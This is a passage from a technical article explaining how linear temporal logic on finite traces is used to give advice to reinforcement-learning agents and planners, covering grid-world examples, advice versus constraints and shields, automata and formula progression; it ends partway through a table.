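# Temporal-logic advice for reinforcement-learning agents and planners

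## The agent, the planner and the logic

Temporal-logic advice is a recommendation about how a program should behave over time, in a form that a person can read and a program can check. "Get the key and then go to the door" is one such recommendation. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, it becomes

F(at(key) ∧ X F at(door))

where F stands for "eventually", X for "next" and ∧ for "and". Read piece by piece: at some point the agent is at the key, and at some point after that it is at the door. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed LTL as a language for giving this kind of advice to programs that learn by trial and error. The advice may be incomplete, suboptimal or simply wrong, and the program stays free to depart from it, which is what separates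 advice from a constraint.

### Agents, planners and a small world to put them in

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run, without being told which actions are right. A planner searches through possible sequences of actions before it acts, which requires a model or a simulator of the environment. The two overlap. R-MAX, the algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues adapted, is a reinforcement-learning agent that builds a model from its own experience and then plans with it. Usage also varies. Skaisgiris (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Temporal Advice Formulae for Guiding Planners*, counts reinforcement learning as one method of planning.

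Toro Icarte and colleagues work with a grid world, a map of squares that holds walls, nails, keys and doors. The simplest version has one key and one red door. The agent starts on a fixed square and moves up, down, left or right. Moves always succeed unless a wall or a locked door is in the way. The agent picks up the key automatically when it steps on the key's square, and it can enter the door's square only if it has a key. Each action brings a reward of −1, except that stepping on nails brings −10 and reaching the red door with the key brings +1000 and ends the episode.

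So a 20-move route with no nails scores 19 × (−1) + 1000 = 981. If one of those squares has nails on it, the total drops by 9, to 972. A detour around the nails scores one point more than crossing them if it adds eight steps, and one point less if it adds ten.

This world is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model for such problems. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include whether the agent has the key as well as its position, because the same move into the door succeeds with the key and fails without it.

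A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent or planner looks for the policy with the largest expected total of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t and R is the reward. A value function estimates that total from a given state onwards. When γ is 1, as in the experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the best achievable values are easy to work out by hand. The value is 1000 when the agent has the key and is one move from the red door, and 999 when it has the key and is two moves away. The value is 970 when the agent is on the square next to the door without the key, if fetching the key and coming back takes 30 moves over clean ground.

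The agent begins with none of these numbers. Until it has carried the key to the red door once, it has received only rewards of −1 and −10. From those it can learn that nails are worse than bare floor, but a step towards the key and a step away from it both bring −1. A reward that arrives only after a long run of correct choices is called sparse, and it leaves the agent to search more or less blindly. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) describes the same difficulty for agents rewarded for satisfying a formula, which may reach several useful halfway points without being able to tell that they are useful.

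The larger the world, the more combinations of state and action R-MAX has to try. One of the maps that Toro Icarte and colleagues used measures 25 by 50 squares. With the key either taken or not, and four actions in each state, there are at most 10,000 combinations, and plain R-MAX found an optimal policy on that map.

They also generated ten harder maps at random, each a chain of four 25-by-25 rooms connected by doors. Each room has three cookies, which are worth 10 points each and disappear when the agent reaches them. The maps also contain holes, which make the agent lose 1000 points and end the episode. A state now has to record which of the twelve cookies are left, so there are up to 2,500 × 4,096 states, or about ten million, not counting keys and doors. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. R-MAX learns about each state separately, so a learner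 that generalises from one state to similar ones might do better. But 50,000 steps is already a lot for a physical robot, which wears out its parts and can damage itself or its surroundings while it explores.

### Facts, labels and traces

A person gives advice in terms of keys and doors, but the agent's state is a set of coordinates and a few flags. To connect the two, the designer chooses propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state, and a labelling function that maps each state to the propositions true in it. Toro Icarte and colleagues build their propositions from one predicate, "at", and a name for every object on the map. For example, at(key) is true exactly when the agent is at the key's location, and at(nail1), at(nail2) and at(door) work the same way.

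This list determines what anyone can advise. If the designer never named the nails, no formula can mention them, even if the agent's own state records where they are. Skaisgiris adds a proposition for each action to the list, so that a formula can recommend "move up" as well as "be at the key".

An episode produces a trace, a finite sequence λ₀, λ₁, …, λₙ in which each λᵢ is the set of propositions true at instant i. When actions count as propositions, the trace also records what the agent did. Whether a formula holds for an episode depends only on this trace.

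### The logic of finite traces

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977 (Lamport 2010, *Temporal Logic*). Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a specification language for concurrent programs, and its standard form describes traces that never end, whereas episodes are finite. Planning researchers had applied LTL formulas to finite sequences for years with little discussion of what changes in the finite case. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) set out to fill that gap in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, and they call the finite version LTLf.

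Its formulas start from propositions and combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), together with four temporal operators. Let φ and ψ be any formulas, i an instant of the trace and n the last instant. Then:

- X φ ("next φ") holds at i when i is not the last instant and φ holds at i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at i when φ holds at some instant j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- G φ ("always φ") holds at i when φ holds at every instant j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
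- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at i when ψ holds at some instant j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every instant from i up to but not including j.

A proposition holds at i when it belongs to λᵢ, and a formula is true of the whole trace when it holds at instant 0. Many texts, including Toro Icarte and colleagues', write X as a circle, F as a diamond and G as a box. Only the temporal operators X and U are necessary, because F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that ¬φ never holds.

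The definitions differ from everyday English in two ways. The present counts as part of the future, so an agent standing on the key already satisfies F at(key). And φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is false if ψ never comes true, even if φ holds the whole time.

An episode of three moves has four instants. For example, the agent starts on an empty square, steps onto the key, crosses a square of nails and reaches the red door.

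| Instant | True propositions | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | at(key) | −1 |
| 2 | at(nail1) | −10 |
| 3 | at(door) | +1000 |

The formula G ¬at(nail1) means "never be at nail 1". Its subformula ¬at(nail1) holds at instants 0 and 1 but fails at instant 2. That one failure makes the formula false of this trace, whatever the agent does at instant 3.

The next formula, ¬at(door) U at(key), means "stay away from the door until you are at the key". The agent reaches the key at instant 1. The only earlier instant is 0, when the agent is not at the door, so the formula is true. It doesn't matter that the agent reaches the door at instant 3, because "until" does not restrict what happens after the agent reaches the key.

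The formula from the opening, F(at(key) ∧ X F at(door)), has nested operators, so it is easiest to evaluate the innermost part at every instant first and then work outwards.

| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F at(door) | true | true | true | true |
| X F at(door) | true | true | true | false |
| at(key) ∧ X F at(door) | false | true | false | false |
| F(at(key) ∧ X F at(door)) | true | true | false | false |

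The last entry in the second row is false because instant 3 has no successor. The third row is true only where the agent is at the key and reaches the door at a later instant. An entry in the fourth row is true if the third row is true at that instant or a later one. The fourth row is true at instant 0, so the trace satisfies the formula. This agent got the key and then went to the door, stepped on nails along the way, and earned 989.

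### From English to formulas

Shorter formulas for "get the key and then go to the door" have a different meaning. F at(key) ∧ F at(door) requires both visits but allows them in either order. F(at(key) ∧ F at(door)) gets the order right, except that an agent could satisfy it in a single instant if the key and door shared a square. The X in the full formula rules that out. Even the full formula allows the agent to wander for a hundred steps between the key and the door, or to visit the key twice.

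"Always avoid nails" needs one clause per nail. For a map with three of them the formula is

G(¬at(nail1) ∧ ¬at(nail2) ∧ ¬at(nail3))

which Toro Icarte and colleagues shorten to G ∀(n ∈ nails).¬at(n), "always, for every n among the nails, not at n". The "for every" sign adds no power to the language. It abbreviates a long "and" over a finite list of objects.

Joining the two pieces of advice with ∧ gives "get the key, then go to the door, and never step on nails". This formula is false for the three-move episode, and also for an episode in which the agent steps on the nails and never finds the key. A true-or-false result doesn't distinguish between these episodes, which is one reason why programs that use advice track the agent's progress with a graph called an automaton.

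The word "before" can be translated into temporal logic as either until (U) or weak until (W). One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples of advice is "Turn out the lights before you leave the office". With until, this becomes ¬leave U lights-out, and a worker who stays at the desk all night with the lights on violates it because the lights never go out. Most people would not count that as ignoring the advice. Weak until does not require the second condition ever to hold. The formula φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or if φ holds to the end. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) lists this pattern, ¬b W a, as the standard way to express that b may happen only after a has.

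### What changes when the trace ends

Most of the problems at the end of a finite trace come from the "next" operator, X. At the last instant X φ is false whatever φ is, so X ¬at(nail1) is false even though no nail follows, while ¬X at(nail1) is true. On an infinite trace the two formulas are equivalent, because there is always a next instant. The correct formula for the advice "don't step on nail 1 straight after taking the key" is therefore G(at(key) → ¬X at(nail1)). With X ¬at(nail1) on the right-hand side, an episode that ended at the key would count as a violation.

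Specialists have made this mistake. DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, has a template meant to stop task B from coming directly after task A. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that on finite traces the template also forbids A from being the last task, which its usual informal description does not mention. Moving the "not" in front of the "next" fixes this.

Some formulas mean different things on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F at(door) means that the agent is at the door infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the agent is at the door at the final instant, because F at(door) must hold there too and no later instants remain.

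Suppose a person advises an agent to patrol two rooms by visiting room A at some point, going to room B at some later time whenever it has been in A, and going back to A at some later time whenever it has been in B. The agent cannot be in both rooms at once. An infinite trace can satisfy this advice, but no finite trace can, because the last visit to either room always requires a later visit to the other. An agent could therefore patrol faultlessly throughout a finite episode and still fail the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form to show how much the two logics differ.

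### Order without a clock

LTL represents the order in which things happen, not when they happen, as Skaisgiris notes. An agent satisfies F at(key) whether it reaches the key at instant 1 or instant 40,000. The reason is clear from Lamport's account of the logic, in which every temporal formula has a hidden variable for time. With that variable written out, "whenever P holds, Q eventually holds" becomes "for every t at which P holds, there is an s ≥ t at which Q holds". The formula requires only that s be no earlier than t, so the gap between them can be any length.

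One can count steps by nesting "next" operators, written X. The formula at(key) ∨ X at(key) ∨ X X at(key) is true when the agent is at the key now or within two steps. These are steps of the MDP, so each may represent a millisecond of motor control or a day of deliveries. Such formulas grow with the deadline, so "within 500 steps" can be written but is hard to read. Some kinds of counting are impossible in LTLf. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, for example, no LTLf formula can express that a trace has an even number of instants.

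"Get the key" therefore does not imply urgency, although a person who shouts it at someone in a maze probably means "soon". In the grid world, the agent has a reason to hurry because it receives a reward of −1 for every action.

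## How advice differs from a constraint, a goal and a reward

The formula for "always avoid nails", G ∀(n ∈ nails).¬at(n), is the same whatever a designer uses it for. As advice, it only influences what the agent tries first, without changing the rewards or ruling out any policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe advice as guidance and constraints as pruning.

### One formula, four uses

Suppose the agent already has the key and can reach the red door by two routes. On the short route, it takes four steps before the door, one of them onto nails, and loses 3 × 1 + 10 = 13 points. On the detour, it takes 20 steps before the door, all on bare floor, and loses 20 points. Moving onto the door then earns 1000 points on either route, so the short route scores 987 and the detour 980.

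As a hard constraint, the formula rules out every trace that violates it. The agent maximizes reward over the remaining traces, so it takes the detour and loses 7 points. The loss is small because a detour exists. If nails filled the only corridor to the door, the agent could never collect the 1000 points.

When the formula is a task goal, it replaces the reward as the measure of success. "Always avoid nails" is a poor goal by itself, because an agent that never moves achieves it. If "and eventually reach the door" is added, the short route fails and the detour succeeds. But wandering over bare floor for 300 steps before reaching the door would also succeed, and the goal gives no reason to prefer the detour.

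If the formula is used as a reward, the agent receives a bonus, b, at the end of each episode in which it reaches the door without touching nails. The detour then yields 980 + b points and the short route 987, so the agent prefers the detour only if b is more than 7. The designer has to choose b without guidance from the formula. The environment already deducts 9 more points for a nails square than for bare floor, so withholding the bonus penalizes the agent a second time for the same nails.

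When the formula is used as advice, the agent tries the detour first. It may later step on the nails, learn that crossing them loses less reward than walking round them, and settle on the short route.

| Use of "always avoid nails" | Short route | Detour | Route the agent should end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| not used | 987 | 980 | short route |
| hard constraint | excluded | 980 | detour |
| task goal, with "reach the door" | failure | success | detour, or any other route without nails |
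| reward, with a bonus of 5 | 987 | 985 | short route |
| reward, with a bonus of 10 | 987 | 990 | detour |
| advice | 987 | 980 | short route, once the agent has tried it |

The condition in the last row matters because the agent still has to find the better route, even though advice leaves it available. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version of R-MAX, the agent puts off trying new actions that it expects to violate the advice until it can't reach any other untried actions. If training stops before the agent gets to the nails, it takes the detour, as a constrained agent would.

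Constraints and goals are easy to confuse. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that even well-meant advice can produce worse behaviour if a designer treats it as a hard constraint. Their example is an agent advised to get the key and then go to the door, which at first found the quickest way to do that and lost points on nails. But on that map an agent can earn the 1000 points only by getting the key and then going to the door, so the advice would exclude no good route if it were a constraint. It does harm only as a goal, when the agent's whole task is to satisfy it in the fewest steps. "Always avoid nails" is a better example of a constraint that can make behaviour worse.

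### Goals and search control in planning

In planning research, Baier and McIlraith draw a related distinction between temporally extended goals and domain control knowledge in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, and credit it to earlier work by Kabanza and Thiébaux. A temporally extended goal is a property that the plan itself must have, along the way as well as at the end. Their examples include booking a flight only after confirming that the hotel has a room, keeping a door open throughout, and recharging a robot within three states of it lifting something heavy. Control knowledge concerns the search for a whole class of plans, and it usually comes with a separate goal for the final state.

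A planner for a delivery van might be given two rules. "Keep the refrigerated compartment shut until the depot" is a goal, so a plan that opens it early is wrong, however short it is. "Never unload a parcel except at its destination" is control knowledge. A plan that drops a parcel halfway and picks it up again could still deliver everything, and the rule excludes such plans only to shorten the search. On one of Baier and McIlraith's test problems, hand-written control knowledge cut the running time of TLPlan, a planner that uses temporal logic, from 17.5 seconds to 0.4 without changing the goal.

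Advice and control knowledge both guide the search for good behaviour without changing the standard for judging it. Control knowledge can rule plans out, while advice only lowers their priority. TLPlan, for example, discards any partial plan that violates its control formula, so a mistaken formula can remove the plan the user wanted. A designer therefore chooses separately whether a formula describes the result or the search, and whether violating it rules a plan out or only lowers its priority.

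Baier and McIlraith also point out that discarding partial plans works better for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, than for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Always keep the door open" becomes false as soon as a partial plan closes the door, so the planner can discard that plan at once. "Eventually be at home" could still come true after almost any partial plan, so the planner can discard very few. For the same reason, a program can enforce "always avoid nails" one step at a time, but not "get the key".

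### From the advice taker to policy sketches

John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker at a symposium in 1958. In his *Programs with Common Sense*, the program stores information as sentences in a formal language, draws immediate conclusions from them, and acts whenever a conclusion is an instruction. A person could improve its behaviour by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked. McCarthy thought a program could learn only things that it could also be told. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust the weights of different features of a position but could not discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition".

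A later progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes the advice taker as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences, which describe the situation, as well as imperative ones, which give commands. McCarthy saw advantages in both. A machine carries out a list of commands faster and needs no prior knowledge to do so. Declarative sentences let it use what it already knows, and their meaning depends less on their order, so it is easier to add an afterthought. It is also easy to add one to temporal-logic advice. A person who has advised "get the key and then go to the door" can add "and avoid nails" with ∧, without rewriting anything.

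McCarthy's sentences had more authority than advice does in Toro Icarte and colleagues' sense. The program used them as premises and acted on what followed from them, so a false sentence could lead directly to a wrong action.

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) gave advice to an agent that could revise it. An observer watches the agent learn and occasionally makes a suggestion in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of lecture slides on an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives an example from a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. In another example, an agent that is surrounded repeatedly pushes an obstacle east and moves after it.

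The agent's value function is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a number for each action. The system translates each rule into extra units in this network. One unit responds when the rule's conditions hold and raises the number for the recommended action. A two-step rule needs another unit to record that the agent has just taken the first step. Learning from reward can then strengthen the new units or cancel their effect, as with any other part of the network. Torrey, Walker and colleagues used a similar approach to transfer knowledge between tasks as advice, which the learner could refine or discard.

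In the experiments Nandivada reports, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, compared with 1.32 for agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Agents improved at what their advice addressed. Advice about being surrounded raised the average survival time from 32.7 actions to 46.2, and advice about eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44. All four sets were helpful, so the experiments don't show how well an agent recovers from bad advice.

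Maclin and Shavlik let an observer give advice at any time and found that it improved the expected reward at whatever stage it came, although Toro Icarte and colleagues credit them with the first use in reinforcement learning of advice given before the agent starts. The bigger difference from temporal-logic advice is that their language recommends actions. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues call LTL less prescriptive because it specifies the order in which properties of states should hold and leaves the choice of actions to the agent. To express "get the key" as rules about moves, whoever writes the advice would have to know the way to the key from every square.

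Skaisgiris calls LTL more expressive than Maclin and Shavlik's language. That is fair for advice such as "get the key", but Maclin and Shavlik's language has loops, which can express some things that LTL cannot. If a loop contains two moves and the agent checks the stopping condition only after both, the agent is counting in twos, which no LTLf formula can express.

A policy sketch, a more recent kind of guidance, is a short list of named subtasks that specifies no actions. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) labels each task with one. In the paper's crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". Neither sketch defines "get wood" for the agent, which receives a reward only for finishing the whole task.

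The agent learns what each name in a sketch means by training on many tasks at once. Each name has its own neural network, called a subpolicy, which at every step chooses either an ordinary action or "stop". When it chooses "stop", the next subpolicy in the sketch takes over. Every task with "get wood" in its sketch uses the same subpolicy, so training favours behaviour that helps in all of them. Training starts with short sketches and moves to longer ones once the agent does well, because an agent that acts at random almost never completes a task with four or five subtasks.

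Sketches therefore need no labelling function, whereas a formula about keys can't be used until someone defines at(key). But sketches can express much less. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a list of subgoals cannot express "avoid nails", because avoiding nails is never finished and has no place in a sequence. Nor can it express "get all the cookies" without imposing an order. Three cookies can be collected in six orders and twelve in about 479 million, and a sketch has to pick one. The formula F at(cookie1) ∧ F at(cookie2) ∧ F at(cookie3) lets the agent choose the order.

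A sketch is also more binding than LTL advice in that the agent has to run the subpolicies in the order given, though it is free to decide what each one does.

### Shields and restraining bolts

A shield is a program that enforces a formula as a hard constraint while the agent acts. The agent proposes an action, and the shield either allows it or replaces it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from a temporal-logic formula and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not need the details of the learning algorithm, so a designer can use the same shield with different learners.

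According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield should step in if and only if the agent's behaviour would otherwise be sure to violate the formula at some point. This can require looking several steps ahead. In the grid world, the agent can always turn back at the edge of the nails, so the shield only has to block the final step. If the floor were ice and the agent slid until it hit something, no action would help once it was sliding, so the shield would have to keep it off any stretch of ice that led to nails.

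In all the scenarios in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, agents with shields did at least as well as agents without them, and in most cases they learned better. This is expected when the forbidden actions also lower the agent's score. With the two routes above, a shielded agent would do worse, because the forbidden square is on the best route.

According to the paper, shielding's main drawback is that the designer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Advice needs similar knowledge, since an agent can't avoid nails without some idea of which moves lead to them. An error in that knowledge makes advice less useful, but it can make a shield allow the unsafe actions it was meant to block.

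A restraining bolt leaves every action available and gives the agent extra reward for complying with a formula. Skaisgiris lists restraining bolts with reward machines, which are automata that generate rewards, and describes the bolts as enforcing constraints, but an agent can still gain more by violating the formula. In the example above, a bonus of 5 would not keep the agent off the nails, because crossing them gains it 7. Even when the bonus is large enough, the agent has to learn from experience that complying earns more reward, so it may violate the formula many times first.

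### When to enforce a formula

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' harder maps, falling into a hole ends the episode, so no route through a hole reaches the door. As long as a safe route exists, enforcing "always avoid holes" doesn't rule out the best route, and it prevents every fall the agent would otherwise have while learning.

Unlike a constraint, advice can't guarantee that an agent will never commit a violation. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with enough training in a deterministic world, their advised agent finds an optimal policy however bad the advice is. The proof depends on the agent eventually trying every action it can reach, regardless of the advice. This exploration protects the agent from bad advice, but it also means that an agent that trains for long enough will walk into every hole it can reach. That is harmless in a simulation that restarts after each fall, but not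 for a robot at the top of a staircase, so advice is unsuitable where a single violation is unacceptable.

Skaisgiris similarly holds that formulas should guide the planner softly by default and rule actions out only when someone can prove that full compliance is necessary, for example when the formula describes safe behaviour learned from verified data. Some shields already come with proofs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a method that permits only actions that are provably safe according to a mathematical model of the system.

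If the model is accurate, a proof of this kind shows that permitted actions comply with the formula, but not that the formula is worth complying with. A shield against nails could work perfectly and still lower the agent's score by 7 points in every episode. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, a constraint that is merely suboptimal, not wrong, can eliminate the best policies.

Most advice has had no such check. It is one person's opinion about how to do a task, or the output of a program that has seen a few examples. Even if the examples were verified, a formula could fit all of them and still be wrong about a situation they don't include.

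A designer can also enforce part of a formula and leave the rest as advice. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the whole formula "avoid nails and holes" as advice. Enforcing only the part about holes would prevent every fall and still let the agent discover that the nails are worth crossing. This would be easy in the grid world, because the agent already has the coordinates of every hole and its moves always work as expected. A robot avoiding stairs would first need a reliable model of where they are and how far it might slip.

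## Tracking whether advice is being followed

Two agents following the advice "get the key and then go to the door" stand on the same square between the key and the red door. The one that has already been to the key should go to the door, and the other should go to the key. But no proposition is true on that square for either agent, so a program that reads only the current label can't distinguish them.

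In the grid world, the agent's state records whether it has the key, but it doesn't record most past events. Toro Icarte and colleagues also gave their agent the deliberately misleading advice "go to every nail", and the state doesn't record which nails the agent has visited. The designer could add a flag for every event that advice might mention, but each flag can double the number of states.

It is more efficient to record only what the advice requires. For "key, then door", the agent can be in one of three situations: it has not been to the key, it has been to the key but not to the door since, or it has done both in order. A program can store this record as a position in an automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this, as do Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli (2026), who use advice that a program learned from examples. A program can also store the record as a formula that it rewrites after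 every step.

### The key-and-door automaton

An automaton is a graph of states and edges, in which each edge has a condition on the propositions. Its states are separate from those of the MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a three-state automaton for "get the key and then go to the door".

| State | What remains to be done | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| u0 (start) | get the key, then go to the door | to u0 always; to u1 if at(key) |
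| u1 | go to the door | to u1 always; to u2 if at(door) |
| u2 (accepting) | nothing | to u2 always |

When the agent steps onto the key, two edges out of u0 apply, one to u1 and one back to u0. An automaton that allows this is nondeterministic. The program follows every edge that applies and keeps the set of states they lead to. This set starts as {u0} and doesn't change while the agent crosses bare floor. At the key it becomes {u0, u1}. It then stays the same until the agent reaches the door, where the edge from u1 to u2 adds u2. Because u2 is an accepting state, the episode now satisfies the advice.

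Once the agent has been to the key, keeping u0 in the set serves no purpose for this formula, but it matters for stricter advice such as F(at(key) ∧ X at(door)), "be at the key and, on the next step, at the door". In the automaton for that advice, u1 has no edge back to itself. If the agent steps from the key onto bare floor, u1 drops out of the set, but u0 remains, so the agent can still follow the advice on a second visit to the key.

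Toro Icarte and colleagues use a translation from formulas to automata by Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*. It splits a formula into a part about the present and a part about the next instant, with equivalences such as

F φ ≡ φ ∨ X F φ

which means that φ eventually holds if it holds now or if, from the next instant on, it eventually holds. Applied to the advice, this gives two possibilities. Either the agent is at the key now and "eventually at the door" must hold from the next instant, or the whole formula must hold from the next instant. These are the edge from u0 to u1 and the edge from u0 to itself. Splitting "eventually at the door" in the same way gives the edges out of u1. The translation creates a new state only for a combination of requirements that it has not met before, so the process ends.

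### Why several small automata

The automaton for "avoid nails" has two states, v0 and v1. Its only edges run from v0 to v1 and from v1 to itself, and both require that the agent is not on a nail. For "get the key, then go to the door, and avoid nails", Toro Icarte and colleagues keep one automaton for the key and door and another for the nails, and update both after every step. The episode satisfies the advice if both automata accept it. In a talk on the method, they show that at the start the program derives at(key) from the key-and-door automaton as the fact to aim for and "not on any nail" from the nails automaton as the fact to preserve, and ranks actions accordingly.

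A single automaton for the whole formula would need states for the combinations of progress on its parts. Baier and McIlraith give the example of n goals joined by "and", F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ. The automaton has 2ⁿ states, one for each subset of the goals the agent may have achieved. "Get all the cookies" on a map with twelve cookies would take 4,096 states, while twelve separate two-state automata, one for each cookie, would take 24 in total.

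Exponential growth is the worst case. Baier and McIlraith wrote a set of goals for three planning domains, including one in which a robot has to open every door, deliver some objects and then close the doors. The number of states never exceeded the size of the formula. But they chose reasonably natural goals, and a formula learned from data may not be natural.

A program can split a formula only where "and" or "or" stands outside the temporal operators. It can track F at(key) ∧ F at(door) with two automata, but it needs a single automaton for F(at(key) ∧ at(door)) because both facts must hold at the same instant.

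### Progression

Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, track a formula without building an automaton. After each step, their planner TLPlan replaces the formula with another that describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. They call this progression. If P(φ) is the result of progressing φ through the current instant, the rules are:

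| Formula | Result of progression |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | true if p holds now, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬P(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | P(φ) ∧ P(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | P(φ) ∨ P(ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | P(φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | P(φ) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | P(ψ) ∨ (P(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The program expands "for every object" into an "and" over all the objects, and "for some object" into an "or" over them. It also simplifies as it goes, replacing true ∧ φ with φ and false ∧ φ with false.

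Let KD stand for the advice F(at(key) ∧ X F at(door)). When the agent steps onto the key, the rules give

P(KD) = P(at(key) ∧ X F at(door)) ∨ KD
= (true ∧ F at(door)) ∨ KD
= F at(door) ∨ KD

The agent must now either reach the door eventually or satisfy the original formula from the beginning. These options correspond, respectively, to u1 and u0, the states in the automaton's state set at that moment. The remaining formula and the state set change together throughout the three-move episode from key to nail to door.

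| Instant | True propositions | State set | Formula for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | {u0} | KD |
| 1 | at(key) | {u0, u1} | F at(door) ∨ KD |
| 2 | at(nail1) | {u0, u1} | F at(door) ∨ KD |
| 3 | at(door) | {u0, u1, u2} | true |

Once the agent has been to the key, "or KD" is redundant, because any trace that satisfies KD also reaches the door. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) leaves it out, so the instruction "go to red and then to green" becomes "go to green" when the agent reaches red. Bacchus and Kabanza list simplifications that remove only the constants true and false. With only these, a second visit to the key would add a second copy of F at(door), so a program that tracks long episodes should also remove duplicates.

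Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a trace satisfies a formula from one instant onward if and only if it satisfies the progressed formula from the next instant onward. The program therefore needs no record of the past other than the progressed formula. *LTL2Action* gives a matching result for agents rewarded for completing LTL instructions: the best policy that uses the whole history gets no more reward, on average, than the best policy that uses only the current state and the remaining formula.

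Progression also avoids building one large automaton. For formulas without "for every" or "for some", each update takes time proportional to the formula's length. The formula for "Get all the cookies" starts with twelve parts and loses one whenever the agent reaches a new cookie. This makes 4,096 different formulas possible, but at most 13 of them occur in any one episode.

The rule for X assumes that there is a next instant. Bacchus and Kabanza ensure this by treating the last state of a plan as repeating forever, which can give a different result from LTLf. If the key and the door shared a square and the episode ended there, KD would be true under their convention and false in LTLf. A program that uses LTLf has to handle the last instant separately.

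### Dead ends

An episode has reached a dead end when no continuation can satisfy the formula. For "avoid nails", this happens when the agent first reaches a nail. No edge out of v1 applies there, so the state set becomes empty. Progression gives false ∧ G ¬at(nail1), which simplifies to false.

Automata can detect dead ends that progression misses. For example, an agent might have two rules: whenever it is in room A, it must be in room B on the next step, and whenever it is in B, it must be in A on the next step. An agent that enters either room can't satisfy both rules on a finite trace, because each visit requires another. Baier and McIlraith's automaton for a pair of rules of this form has no edge for entering either room, so its state set becomes empty on the first visit. Under progression, the formula never becomes false as long as the agent keeps alternating between the rooms. Two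 separate automata, one for each rule, also miss the dead end, because a finite trace can satisfy either rule by itself. Splitting a formula this way reduces the number of states but misses conflicts between its parts.

Bacchus and Kabanza accept that progression is incomplete. When it returns false, no continuation can satisfy the formula, but it may not return false in every such case. Finding every dead end would require a theorem prover, which is much slower.

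Both methods also ignore what the environment allows. Suppose a map has two locked doors and one key, and the agent uses the key on the wrong door instead of the red one. It can no longer enter the red door, but the formula F at(door) does not change, because some sequence of propositions would still satisfy it.

TLPlan can prune a path that reaches a dead end, but an agent in the middle of an episode can't undo a step. If the agent kept the empty state set, or the formula "false", the advice would no longer influence it, and after touching one nail it would have no reason to avoid the rest. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore restore the previous state set whenever a set becomes empty. After the agent steps on nail 1, the set for "avoid nails" returns to {v1}, so the advice still applies to the next nail.

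This repair works better with separate automata. Suppose a nail were on the same square as the key. With a single automaton for all the advice, stepping there would empty the set of states, and restoring the previous set would erase the record of reaching the key. With two automata, the program restores only the set for "avoid nails", and the key-and-door automaton still advances to {u0, u1}.

Restoring the set also erases the violation. An agent that has stepped on five nails has the same state set, {v1}, as one that has avoided them all, so measuring compliance requires a separate count of violations. Restoration also weakens deadlines. If the advice is "be at the key on the next step" and the agent is late, the program restores the state in which the key is due on the next step, and does so again after every further miss, so the advice comes to mean "be at the key eventually".

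### Live LTL progress tracking

A state set or a progressed formula may not record how the agent made its progress. Suppose the advice is to visit keys A and B in either order, F at(A) ∧ F at(B). Once the agent has visited both, the remaining formula is "true" whichever came first. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) propose an algorithm that keeps a fuller record by storing whether each subformula is true, false or open at every instant so far. It assigns true or false only when no later event could change the value.

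For KD, the algorithm fills in a truth table while the episode is still running. After the agent has taken the key and stepped on the nail, the table looks like this:

| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 |
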